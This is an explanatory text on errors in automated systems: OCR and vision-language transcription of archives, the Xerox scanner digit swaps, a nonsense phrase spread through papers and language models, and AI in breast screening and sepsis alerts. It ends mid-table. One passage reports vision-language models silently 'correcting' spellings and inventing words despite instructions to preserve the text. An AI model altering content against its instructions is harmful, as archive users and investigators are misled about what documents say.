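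*An Unsupervised method for OCR Post-Correction and Spelling Normalisation for Finnish* (2020) reports that van Strien and colleagues found the effects of OCR errors varied widely by task. It also cites Hill and Hengchen, who compared OCR text of eighteenth-century books with hand-typed versions and concluded that the errors mattered little for quantitative analysis. These findings are compatible because scattered errors matter less when counting words across thousands of books than when searching for one person's name, which may depend on a single word being correct.

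Many organisations now use language models to answer readers' questions from an archive. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, a benchmark for measuring how OCR errors affect such a system. It contains 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and newspapers, with human-checked text for each page. A language model wrote questions from the correct text, and the researchers removed any that a model could answer without the document, leaving 8,498 questions.

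They then ran the same search and answering software on the correct text and on the output of several OCR systems. The F1 scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely an answer matches the expected one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a VLM, and MinerU is a system that handles layout, text and tables in separate steps.

| Where the answer was | Correct text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MinerU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
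| Tables | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| Charts | 32.9 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Paragraphs that must be joined in the right order | 18.7 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Text from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best system overall, lowered the score by 5 points, or 14%, compared with correct text. On questions that depended on reading order, such as those about text that continues in another column, the score fell by more than half with Qwen2.5-VL-72B but hardly at all with MinerU, which uses simple layout rules.

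The researchers also deliberately added two kinds of noise. *Semantic noise* is misrecognised content. The researchers produced it by distorting page images until a second annotator could no longer tell them from naturally damaged ones, then running three OCR systems on them. *Formatting noise* leaves the content correct but changes its markup, such as by writing a table in a different code. Severe semantic noise, which damaged the evidence for more than 60% of questions, cut performance by nearly half for most of the search methods and language models. Formatting noise had little effect on plain-text questions. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered performance by at most 12.7% in search and 9.1% in answering.

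Text with fewer character errors did not reliably lead to better answers. MinerU produced text closer to the correct text than another tool, Marker, did, but searches of Marker's text found more of the evidence (56.6 against 50.1).

The language models in these tests date from 2024, and the larger ones handled damaged text better, so current models may lose less accuracy when they write the answer. However, they can't use a page that the search doesn't return or recover a digit that is missing from the text. According to *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025), later work by Piryani and colleagues still found that character-level errors significantly reduced language models' accuracy on MultiOCR-QA, a multilingual set of questions about OCR text. That paper compares OCR-based search with searching the page images directly, without transcription.

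### Fluent misreadings

Traditional OCR tends to make visible errors, such as "tbe" or "rnodern", which a spelling checker can flag and a reader can recognise as mistakes. A vision-language model (VLM) also draws on what it has learned about language, so its errors are more often real words in plausible sentences.

To isolate this behaviour, Lee and colleagues took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered some words, and rendered the result as 1,455 fully legible pages. Where a page had "prbolem", a system that relied on expectation would return "problem" instead of copying the misspelling. The two traditional programs restored the original spelling of 0% of English words with scrambled letters, the VLM Qwen3.5-4B of 27%, and olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM trained specially for OCR, of 59%.

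Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each type of system relies on language. This does not explain every result, because Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose VLM, rewrote none of the scrambled words. Rewriting is evidently avoidable, and an archive has to test the particular model it plans to use.

Models can alter the text they transcribe even when told not to. Gardella and colleagues instructed every model that accepted free-form prompts to preserve the original spelling and not to invent missing text. Some still corrected the typists' mistakes, and did so inconsistently. One changed "avejas" to the correct Spanish word for bees, "abejas", but kept the misspelling "permamentes". Other errors replaced or added words, which can change a document's meaning. Names and dates are especially vulnerable because they are hard to infer from the surrounding text. These errors matter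 in an archive that investigators use to identify victims of state violence.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar pattern in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters on the page, all five VLMs they tested strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system. The usual error measures obscure such mistakes because they count a wrong letter in a surname the same as one in "the". *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) proposes weighting the character error rate by severity instead.

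Fluent errors can also receive misleadingly high confidence scores. Suppose a faint page names a man called Pereyra. The letter shapes favour "Pereyra" over "Pereira" by 4 to 1, so a program that uses only the shapes gives the correct reading a confidence of 0.80. If readings below 0.95 go to human review, a person checks this one. Now suppose a VLM has learned from its training text that "Pereira" is 100 times as common as "Pereyra". It multiplies the odds from the two sources, so it favours the wrong reading by 100/4, or 25 to 1, with a confidence of 0.96, and no person checks it.

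The confidence score of 0.96 would be accurate in a collection where the name Pereira really is 100 times as common as Pereyra, but in the Pereyra family's papers the reading "Pereira" would be wrong nearly every time. The reliability of the model's confidence therefore depends partly on how closely the archive resembles the model's training text, and historical archives often differ from it greatly.

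Plausible errors also make review harder. A proofreader who sees only the text can correct "tbe", but she can't tell that a name such as "Pereira" is wrong. To catch such errors, she has to compare every name with the image, including those the model transcribed with high confidence, which takes up much of the time saved by automatic transcription.

Developers have tried to make models indicate when they can't read something. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and trained a model with rewards for relying only on what was visible. The model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on accuracy without invented content. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) instead uses a model's internal signals to decide when it should withhold a reading.

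### Digits that changed inside the image

Comparing text with the image works only if the image is right. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, by the German technology researcher David Kriesel, describes a construction plan that came out of a Xerox machine in July 2013 with wrong room sizes. A room of about 22 square metres was next to a much larger one labelled 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one figure on the plan had changed from 21.11 to 14.13.

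OCR was switched off, and the fault did not involve a learned model. It came from the way the machine compressed its scans:

1. The software cut the page image into small pieces, roughly one per character.
2. It grouped pieces that looked alike.
3. It stored one piece from each group and reused it wherever a member of that group had stood.

If the software put a small 6 into a group of 8s, the scan showed a crisp 8 in its place. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between each original piece and its replacement, so the original can be reconstructed exactly. Xerox's software seems not to have stored these differences.

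Because the replacement was a clean copy of a real digit from the same page, the scan showed no sign of damage. People noticed the errors only where the numbers conflicted with other information. The room sizes contradicted the drawing, and in a cost table 65 had become 85 in a column that should have been in ascending order. Scanning the page again did not always help, because while one of Kriesel's test machines made different errors on each run, another made the same ones every time.

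Xerox was slow to recognise the fault. Kriesel reported it on 25 July, and for a week the support staff he reached either did not believe him or were astonished. On 6 August, after he had published his findings, a Xerox vice president told him the company knew the "normal" compression setting could swap characters and had mentioned this in its manuals. Xerox advised customers to use the factory setting, "higher", but Kriesel then reproduced the fault on that setting too. By 12 August Xerox had confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every setting.

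Xerox released the first patches on 22 August for a fault that affected hundreds of thousands of machines. It sold through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines remained unpatched. The patches could not correct eight years of existing scans. If the owner had thrown away the paper, nobody could establish which digits had been on it. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the image format, JBIG2, from archival use, even though it also allows lossless storage.

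### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

OCR software can also introduce errors by joining text from separate columns. A bacteriology article from 1959 has the word "vegetative" in its left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Reading straight across the columns produces "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn scientific papers, reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, found more examples and suggested the 1959 article as a possible source.

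Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase further by giving language models snippets of the original papers and examining how the models continued them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers concluded from developers' disclosures about training data that the models most likely learned the phrase from CommonCrawl, a huge collection of copied web pages.

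The scan may not be the only origin. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translation error could turn "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues think this explains two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 that used the phrase. Those papers appeared before GPT-3, so they could also have put the phrase into its training data. The experiments show that the models had learned the phrase, but they can't show which source they learned it from, or whether a language model wrote any particular paper.

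By April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Several had passed peer reviewers and editors who should have known that no such microscope exists. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, citing the phrase among other problems. Elsevier first defended the phrase in another paper, saying it was short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, and later issued a correction.

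Correcting the papers does not change models that have already learned the phrase. A filter that removed every page containing the phrase from future training data would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. An automated screening tool for scientific papers now flags the phrase, but it can find only errors that people have already identified.

### Unknown users and corrections on top of corrections

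The people who digitised the bacteriology journal could hardly have known that a language model would learn from the text decades later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, uses the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that take a model's output as their input without its maintainers' knowledge. This happens easily when a program writes its output to a file that others can read. The maintainers then can't warn these users of a fault or foresee what a change will break.

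Improving a system's output can harm downstream systems that have adapted to its old errors. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a badly calibrated signal that somebody silently corrects. They also describe *correction cascades*, in which one model learns to fix the output of another and a third learns to fix the output of the second.

A correction written for one OCR program's errors can cancel the benefit of a better program. Eighteenth-century printers used a long s that looks much like an f, so an OCR program reads many instances of "same" as "fame". Suppose a library's OCR program returns "fame" 10,000 times, and 9,500 of these should be "same". The library adds a correction program that changes every "fame" to "same", which repairs 9,500 words and spoils 500. Later it buys a better OCR program that reads all 10,000 words correctly, but the correction program still changes the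 500 true instances of "fame", leaving the same 500 errors as before. The library benefits from the new OCR program only if it removes the correction, and the same applies to anyone who has built a similar correction into their own copy of the system.

Sculley and colleagues suggest building such corrections into the original model. They also recommend restricting access to users who identify themselves, and keeping a fixed version of an output until its users have checked the new one. However, fixed versions go out of date and somebody has to maintain them. Restricting access to public web text would defeat the purpose of putting the archive online.

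### Checks that don't depend on one reading

The simplest protection against misread digits is a number that contains its own check. An organisation might choose the last digit of each account number so that all the digits add up to a multiple of 10, as in 46181, which adds up to 20. If a scanner turns the 6 into an 8, the sum becomes 22 and the software rejects the number. If it also turns the 8 into a 6, the result is 48161, which adds up to 20 again and passes. Check digits that give each position a different weight catch more of these paired errors. Most numbers in old documents have no check digit, but some can be checked against other figures, such as a column of entries against its total or a room's area against its length and width.

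Reference lists help with names and places, as the postal address database does with streets. In an archive, they can also introduce errors similar to those of a VLM. Software that checks names against a list of common surnames will flag "Pereyra" as a likely error, and if it automatically picks the nearest listed name, it will change it to "Pereira". It is safer to use the list to select names for a person to check.

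A second reader can catch plausible-looking errors if it makes different mistakes from the first. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described a system that combined two OCR programs with millions of human readers. Websites were already asking visitors to type distorted words to prove they were human, and the system used words from scanned books and newspapers instead.

The two programs first read each page separately. The system marked about 25% of words as suspicious, either because the programs disagreed on them or because they were not in an English dictionary. It then showed each suspicious word to visitors next to a control word with a known answer. A visitor who typed the control word correctly was probably human and careful, so the system counted their other answer as a vote. Each human answer was worth one vote and each program's reading half a vote. A spelling needed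 2.5 votes to win, so two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were enough. About 68% of suspicious words needed only two human answers.

The researchers tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles from the New York Times archive, containing 24,080 words. A single OCR program got 3,976 words wrong (83.5% accuracy), while reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong (99.1%). Two professional typists prepared the reference text, and their version originally contained 189 errors, so reCAPTCHA came close to professional quality. Like the postal operators, the visitors saw the image of the word but not the OCR program's reading of it.

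The results also show that the two programs' errors were not independent. Both programs were wrong on 7.3% of words. If each had an error rate of 16.5% and their errors were independent, that figure would be 2.7%. Faded ink is hard for any program to read. reCAPTCHA's most common errors came from words that the programs had divided or aligned badly, including some that both had missed entirely, which visitors could not correct because the system never displayed them.

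Two VLMs may be even less independent, because they were trained on similar text and may both be biased toward "problem" or "Pereira". Pairing a VLM with a traditional OCR program is better, since the traditional program is unlikely to make the same fluent substitution. A person can check the image where the two disagree.

That person needs the image to be one click away from the text, along with a record of the scanner and its compression setting, the OCR program and version, and any later corrections. Sculley and colleagues make a similar recommendation for model outputs in general, which programs too often pass on as numbers with no information about the model that produced them. With such a record, an archive can run a better OCR program over its old images or find every page that came from a faulty scanner. The Xerox case shows that the stored image must also be lossless. For documents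 that may serve as evidence, the paper originals are worth keeping too.

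## Breast-cancer screening: AI alongside the radiologist

Breast screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. A radiologist examines breast X-rays (mammograms) and either clears the woman or *recalls* her for further tests. European programmes normally use *double reading*, where two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. In Sweden and Germany, screening finds cancer in roughly 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on images of healthy women.

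If radiologists recall a healthy woman, further tests usually show within weeks that she doesn't have cancer. But a missed cancer may not be found for a year or two. Doctors call it an *interval cancer* if they diagnose it between a clear screening and the next one. A screening programme therefore learns about many of its errors much later than a post office or a bank does.

Software can mark suspicious areas on the images, assign a score that determines how many people read them, or show a warning only after the radiologist has judged them normal. One model could produce all three outputs, but each reaches the radiologist at a different time.

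### Marks on the image

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved it for mammography in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002. By 2008 American clinics used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Later studies did not show that CAD improved screening. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied ordinary American clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists read less accurately overall with CAD. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) adds that detection of *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do harm, rose by 34% in Fenton's study. The rise could have been due to chance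 (p = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD and also found no improvement in accuracy.

An experiment from 2003 helps to explain these results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom later developed interval cancers. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked the images of 73 of the 89 healthy women. With the marks, radiologists detected cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

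That trade-off looks reasonable in the experiment, where a quarter of the women had cancer. Among 1,000 women of whom 5 have cancer, the same changes would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women. This is only a rough guide, because the cancers in the experiment were unusually hard to detect and screening had already missed them. But it shows why marks that help in a laboratory can still lead to too many extra recalls for each additional cancer found in a clinic.

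### A score that decides how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used newer software, called Transpara, mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked:

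1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also offered marks on the image, but radiologists had instructions to read the images first and switch the marks on at the end.
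4. The radiologists were to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.
5. They could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The reduction in readings comes almost entirely from step 2. If two radiologists each read the images of 1,000 women, they make 2,000 readings. If one radiologist reads the images of 90% of the women and two each read those of the other 10%, the total is 900 + 200 = 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer.

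The trial came close to this. Only 7.2% of the women received a score of 10, and the software failed to score another 0.7%. Consensus meetings added readings in both groups, bringing the totals to about 1,155 readings per 1,000 women with AI and 2,075 without. The interval cancers in the last row of the table come from a two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

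| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless.

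An earlier safety analysis by Lång and colleagues shows how well the score sorted roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The last row includes 490 women in the highest-risk 1%, and 136 of them had cancer, accounting for more than half of all the cancers found. The table can't show cancers that the software scored low and the single radiologist also missed, which is why the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers.

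The trial's designers asked whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Gommers and colleagues estimated a 12% decrease, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The result rules out an increase above the designers' 20% limit. It does not establish a benefit, although Lund University's announcement leads with "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

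The trial also reported higher sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers that screening detects:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%, without. Most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Finding more harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity, so the increase alone can't be used to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. The types of cancer in the trial suggest early detection. The next screening rounds should give better evidence, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

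Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the images at a single centre that used one make of mammography machine. Results elsewhere have been less striking. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies from 2017 to 2024, with about a million examinations, and found practically the same detection and recall rates with AI as with double reading. The evidence that AI reduces workload is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases detection. Britain's health service has begun a trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether one specialist is enough to read most images, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

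In all of these arrangements, a radiologist still decides whom to recall. Lång and colleagues give a medical reason for this and a legal one, which is that existing liability rules cover a radiologist's decision, while the legal position of software that reads alone is uncertain. But the radiologist now clears most women without a colleague's second look. Lång's team had worried that radiologists anxious about this would send more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate hardly changed.

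### A warning after the radiologist has decided

Radiologists in the German PRAIM study saw less of the software's output. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software called Vara MG, which tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these without marks. The software shows a warning only if she judges one normal, and then points to the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. It shows nothing for the remaining 40% or so, which the model cannot confidently classify either way. Two radiologists still read every examination.

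The safety net interrupted radiologists far less often than the old marks did. In the AI group of 260,739 women, it showed 2,233 warnings, about one for every 117 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of the warnings shown concerned a woman with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. However, a second radiologist also read the images, often without the software, and might have found some of them anyway.

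Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct. An NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, suggests that some were. It used past examinations of 50,000 women and replaced the second reader with AI, with radiologists arbitrating disagreements. The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected its warnings about some women who later turned out to have cancer.

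In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without. Unlike MASAI, the study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual program for the others. This left more of the suspicious cases, and so more of the cancers, in the group without AI.

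Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with *overlap weighting*. They estimated the probability e that a given set of radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination with a given tag. Each examination read with AI gets weight 1 − e, and each one read without it gets weight e. Suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of 100 examinations with the same tag, so e is 0.9. The 90 count as 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the other 10 count as 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the two groups carry equal weight.

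The correction makes a large difference to the results:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before weighting, radiologists found about 8% more cancers with AI and recalled 16% more women. The claim that AI raised detection without raising recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. The model is sensible, and alternative methods gave similar answers, but weighting can only balance factors that the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened the other viewer because an image looked difficult at first glance, the data don't include her reason. Employees of Vara, the company that sells the software, also co-wrote the paper. PRAIM's strength is that it covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists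 and five makes of machine, whereas MASAI covered one centre and one make.

### Choosing between the software and the radiologist

PRAIM's radiologists read even the examinations tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving these unread would have cut the reading workload by 56.7%. Compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher, nearly as large an increase as the one observed. However, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 tagged examinations, about one in 7,700.

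CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, uses past cases to determine when to make such a handover. It is a simple form of learning to defer. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the radiologist's opinion and the eventual diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the model and the radiologists were right at each score level, and it learns the range of scores in which to hand the case to a radiologist.

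Suppose the model had been right on 99.8% of cases with scores below 0.1 and radiologists on 99.5%, while for scores between 0.4 and 0.6 the model had been right on 70% and radiologists on 85%. CoDoC would use the model's answer for the low scores and refer the middle ones to a radiologist. It doesn't need the image or access to the model's internals, so a hospital could add it to software bought from someone else.

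Screening suits this method better than mail does, because radiologists have read every examination in the archive, including the easy ones. Dvijotham and colleagues reported that, on past British screening data, the method produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. However, the radiologists had read these examinations during ordinary screening. They may read differently when they receive only the cases that are difficult for the software, and measuring that difference requires a live trial.

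### When the software suggests the wrong answer

CoDoC keeps the radiologist's and the software's opinions separate, but in most clinics the radiologist sees the software's opinion and has to decide how much to rely on it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were correct in the ten practice cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

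| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group chose the right category more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time.

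The figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. They compare cases with correct suggestions to cases with incorrect ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms unaided. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same action. Still, a gap of 37 to 60 percentage points is hard to explain without automation bias.

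### When radiologists give the software too little weight

Radiologists can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, and asked for their own probabilities. On average, the AI estimates did not improve the radiologists' performance, and the radiologists gave them less weight than they deserved, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its experiment with these data and reports automation neglect in both.

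The standard for "deserved" is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write with odds:

odds after seeing the AI = odds before × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

The value of w is 1 for a radiologist who uses the evidence fully and 0 for one who ignores it. Suppose she puts the probability of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is 6 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. With w = 1, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. With w = 0.5, her probability rises to only 38%.

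Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which has the opposite effect. The radiologist and the software look at the same image, so she has already taken some of the software's evidence into account. If both are responding to the same shadow, then once her reading is known, the software's output might be only twice as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, and the right answer would be 33%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent counts the shadow twice. Given both mistakes, the researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the software than to have them work on it together. CoDoC also assigns cases this way.

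Automation neglect is compatible with what Dratsch and colleagues found. A radiologist who shifts her assessment only halfway towards the AI's suggestion gives a good system too little weight, but she still shifts in the wrong direction when the suggestion is wrong.

### Why trials can show benefit when experiments show bias

If experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions so often, one might expect MASAI to have gone badly. A large part of the explanation is how often the software is wrong. Let a be a radiologist's accuracy when the suggestion is right, b her accuracy when it is wrong, c her accuracy without any suggestion and e the share of suggestions that are wrong. The software helps on balance if

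(1 − e)a + eb > c,

which means e < (a − c)/(a − b).

The very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when the software's suggestion was right (a) and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong (b). If their unaided accuracy were 75%, a figure made up for illustration, the software would help them as long as fewer than about 20% of its suggestions were wrong. In the experiment 30% were wrong, so their overall accuracy was 71%. With only 5% wrong, it would have been 80%, assuming the same bias towards the software's suggestions. However, people may well check less carefully when errors become rare.

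Radiologists in MASAI also had plenty of practice in disagreeing with the AI. Of the 2,875 women with a score of 10 in the safety analysis, 93% did not receive a cancer diagnosis at screening, and the radiologists recalled only 416. Even in the highest-risk 1%, where they were instructed to recall unless the finding was obviously false, they recalled fewer than 40%. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which would encourage them to trust the eleventh.

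The order of work differed as well. A BI-RADS suggestion is a complete answer, like the 1,820.00 already in the invoice clerk's box. MASAI's radiologists saw a score that did not show where a cancer might be, and they turned on the AI's marks after their own reading. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, expecting low scores to make them less inclined to recall women, which would reduce false positives, and high scores to make them more alert, which would reduce missed cancers. PRAIM's designers showed the warning late to limit automation bias, though they accepted that the "normal" tag might make use of that bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning.

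Finally, the studies compare different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared the same radiologists' performance when the suggestions they saw were right and when they were wrong. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, who also made mistakes. In the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the group without AI was open to a similar bias. A screening programme that uses AI can therefore do better than pairs working without it, even if some of its radiologists miss cancers because the AI gave a low score.

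MASAI can't show how often that happened. To measure it, a programme could hide the score on a random sample of low-risk examinations and compare the results. The sample would have to be very large, because radiologists found only 6 cancers among more than 30,000 women with scores of 1 to 7.

### When the software or its users change

A trial's result also depends on software versions and thresholds, which can change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that Transpara's newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, which MASAI used. A hospital that installs the update and keeps the rule "two radiologists for a score of 10" therefore changes which women get a second reader, even though its protocol stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical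 implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google ran its own mammography system alongside live screening at 12 NHS sites, the new data differed enough from the old that it had to reset the threshold.

Radiologists' habits also change as they use AI. The best figures come from scans for blood clots in the lungs, not breast screening. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported at first, and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The rise in agreement alone can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it as closely.

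## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who don't have sepsis. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks every patient's record around the clock and warns staff when the risk looks high.

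A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, so a false alert takes time from another patient. Mammography software, by contrast, marks images that a radiologist would read anyway.

### From the record to the bedside

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, it worked roughly like this, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*:

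1. Staff enter vital signs, laboratory results, orders and medicines in the patient's record.
2. Every 20 minutes, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100.
3. If the score is 6 or higher, the software raises an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital's operations committee chose 6.
4. A nurse or doctor checks the patient and may order tests, such as a blood culture to look for bacteria or a measurement of lactate, which rises when organs get too little oxygen.
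5. A doctor decides whether to give antibiotics and fluids.

A patient whose score rises from 5 to 6 has hardly changed, but at 6 someone has to review the case. The committee couldn't calculate this threshold from costs, as Chow's rule does for mail, because the rule needs calibrated probabilities and the model's scores were poorly calibrated. A hospital can instead count how many alerts each threshold would have produced among its past patients, and how many of the flagged patients had sepsis.

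### One correct alert in eight

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore raised alerts in 843 hospitalisations with sepsis and 6,128 without.

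| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

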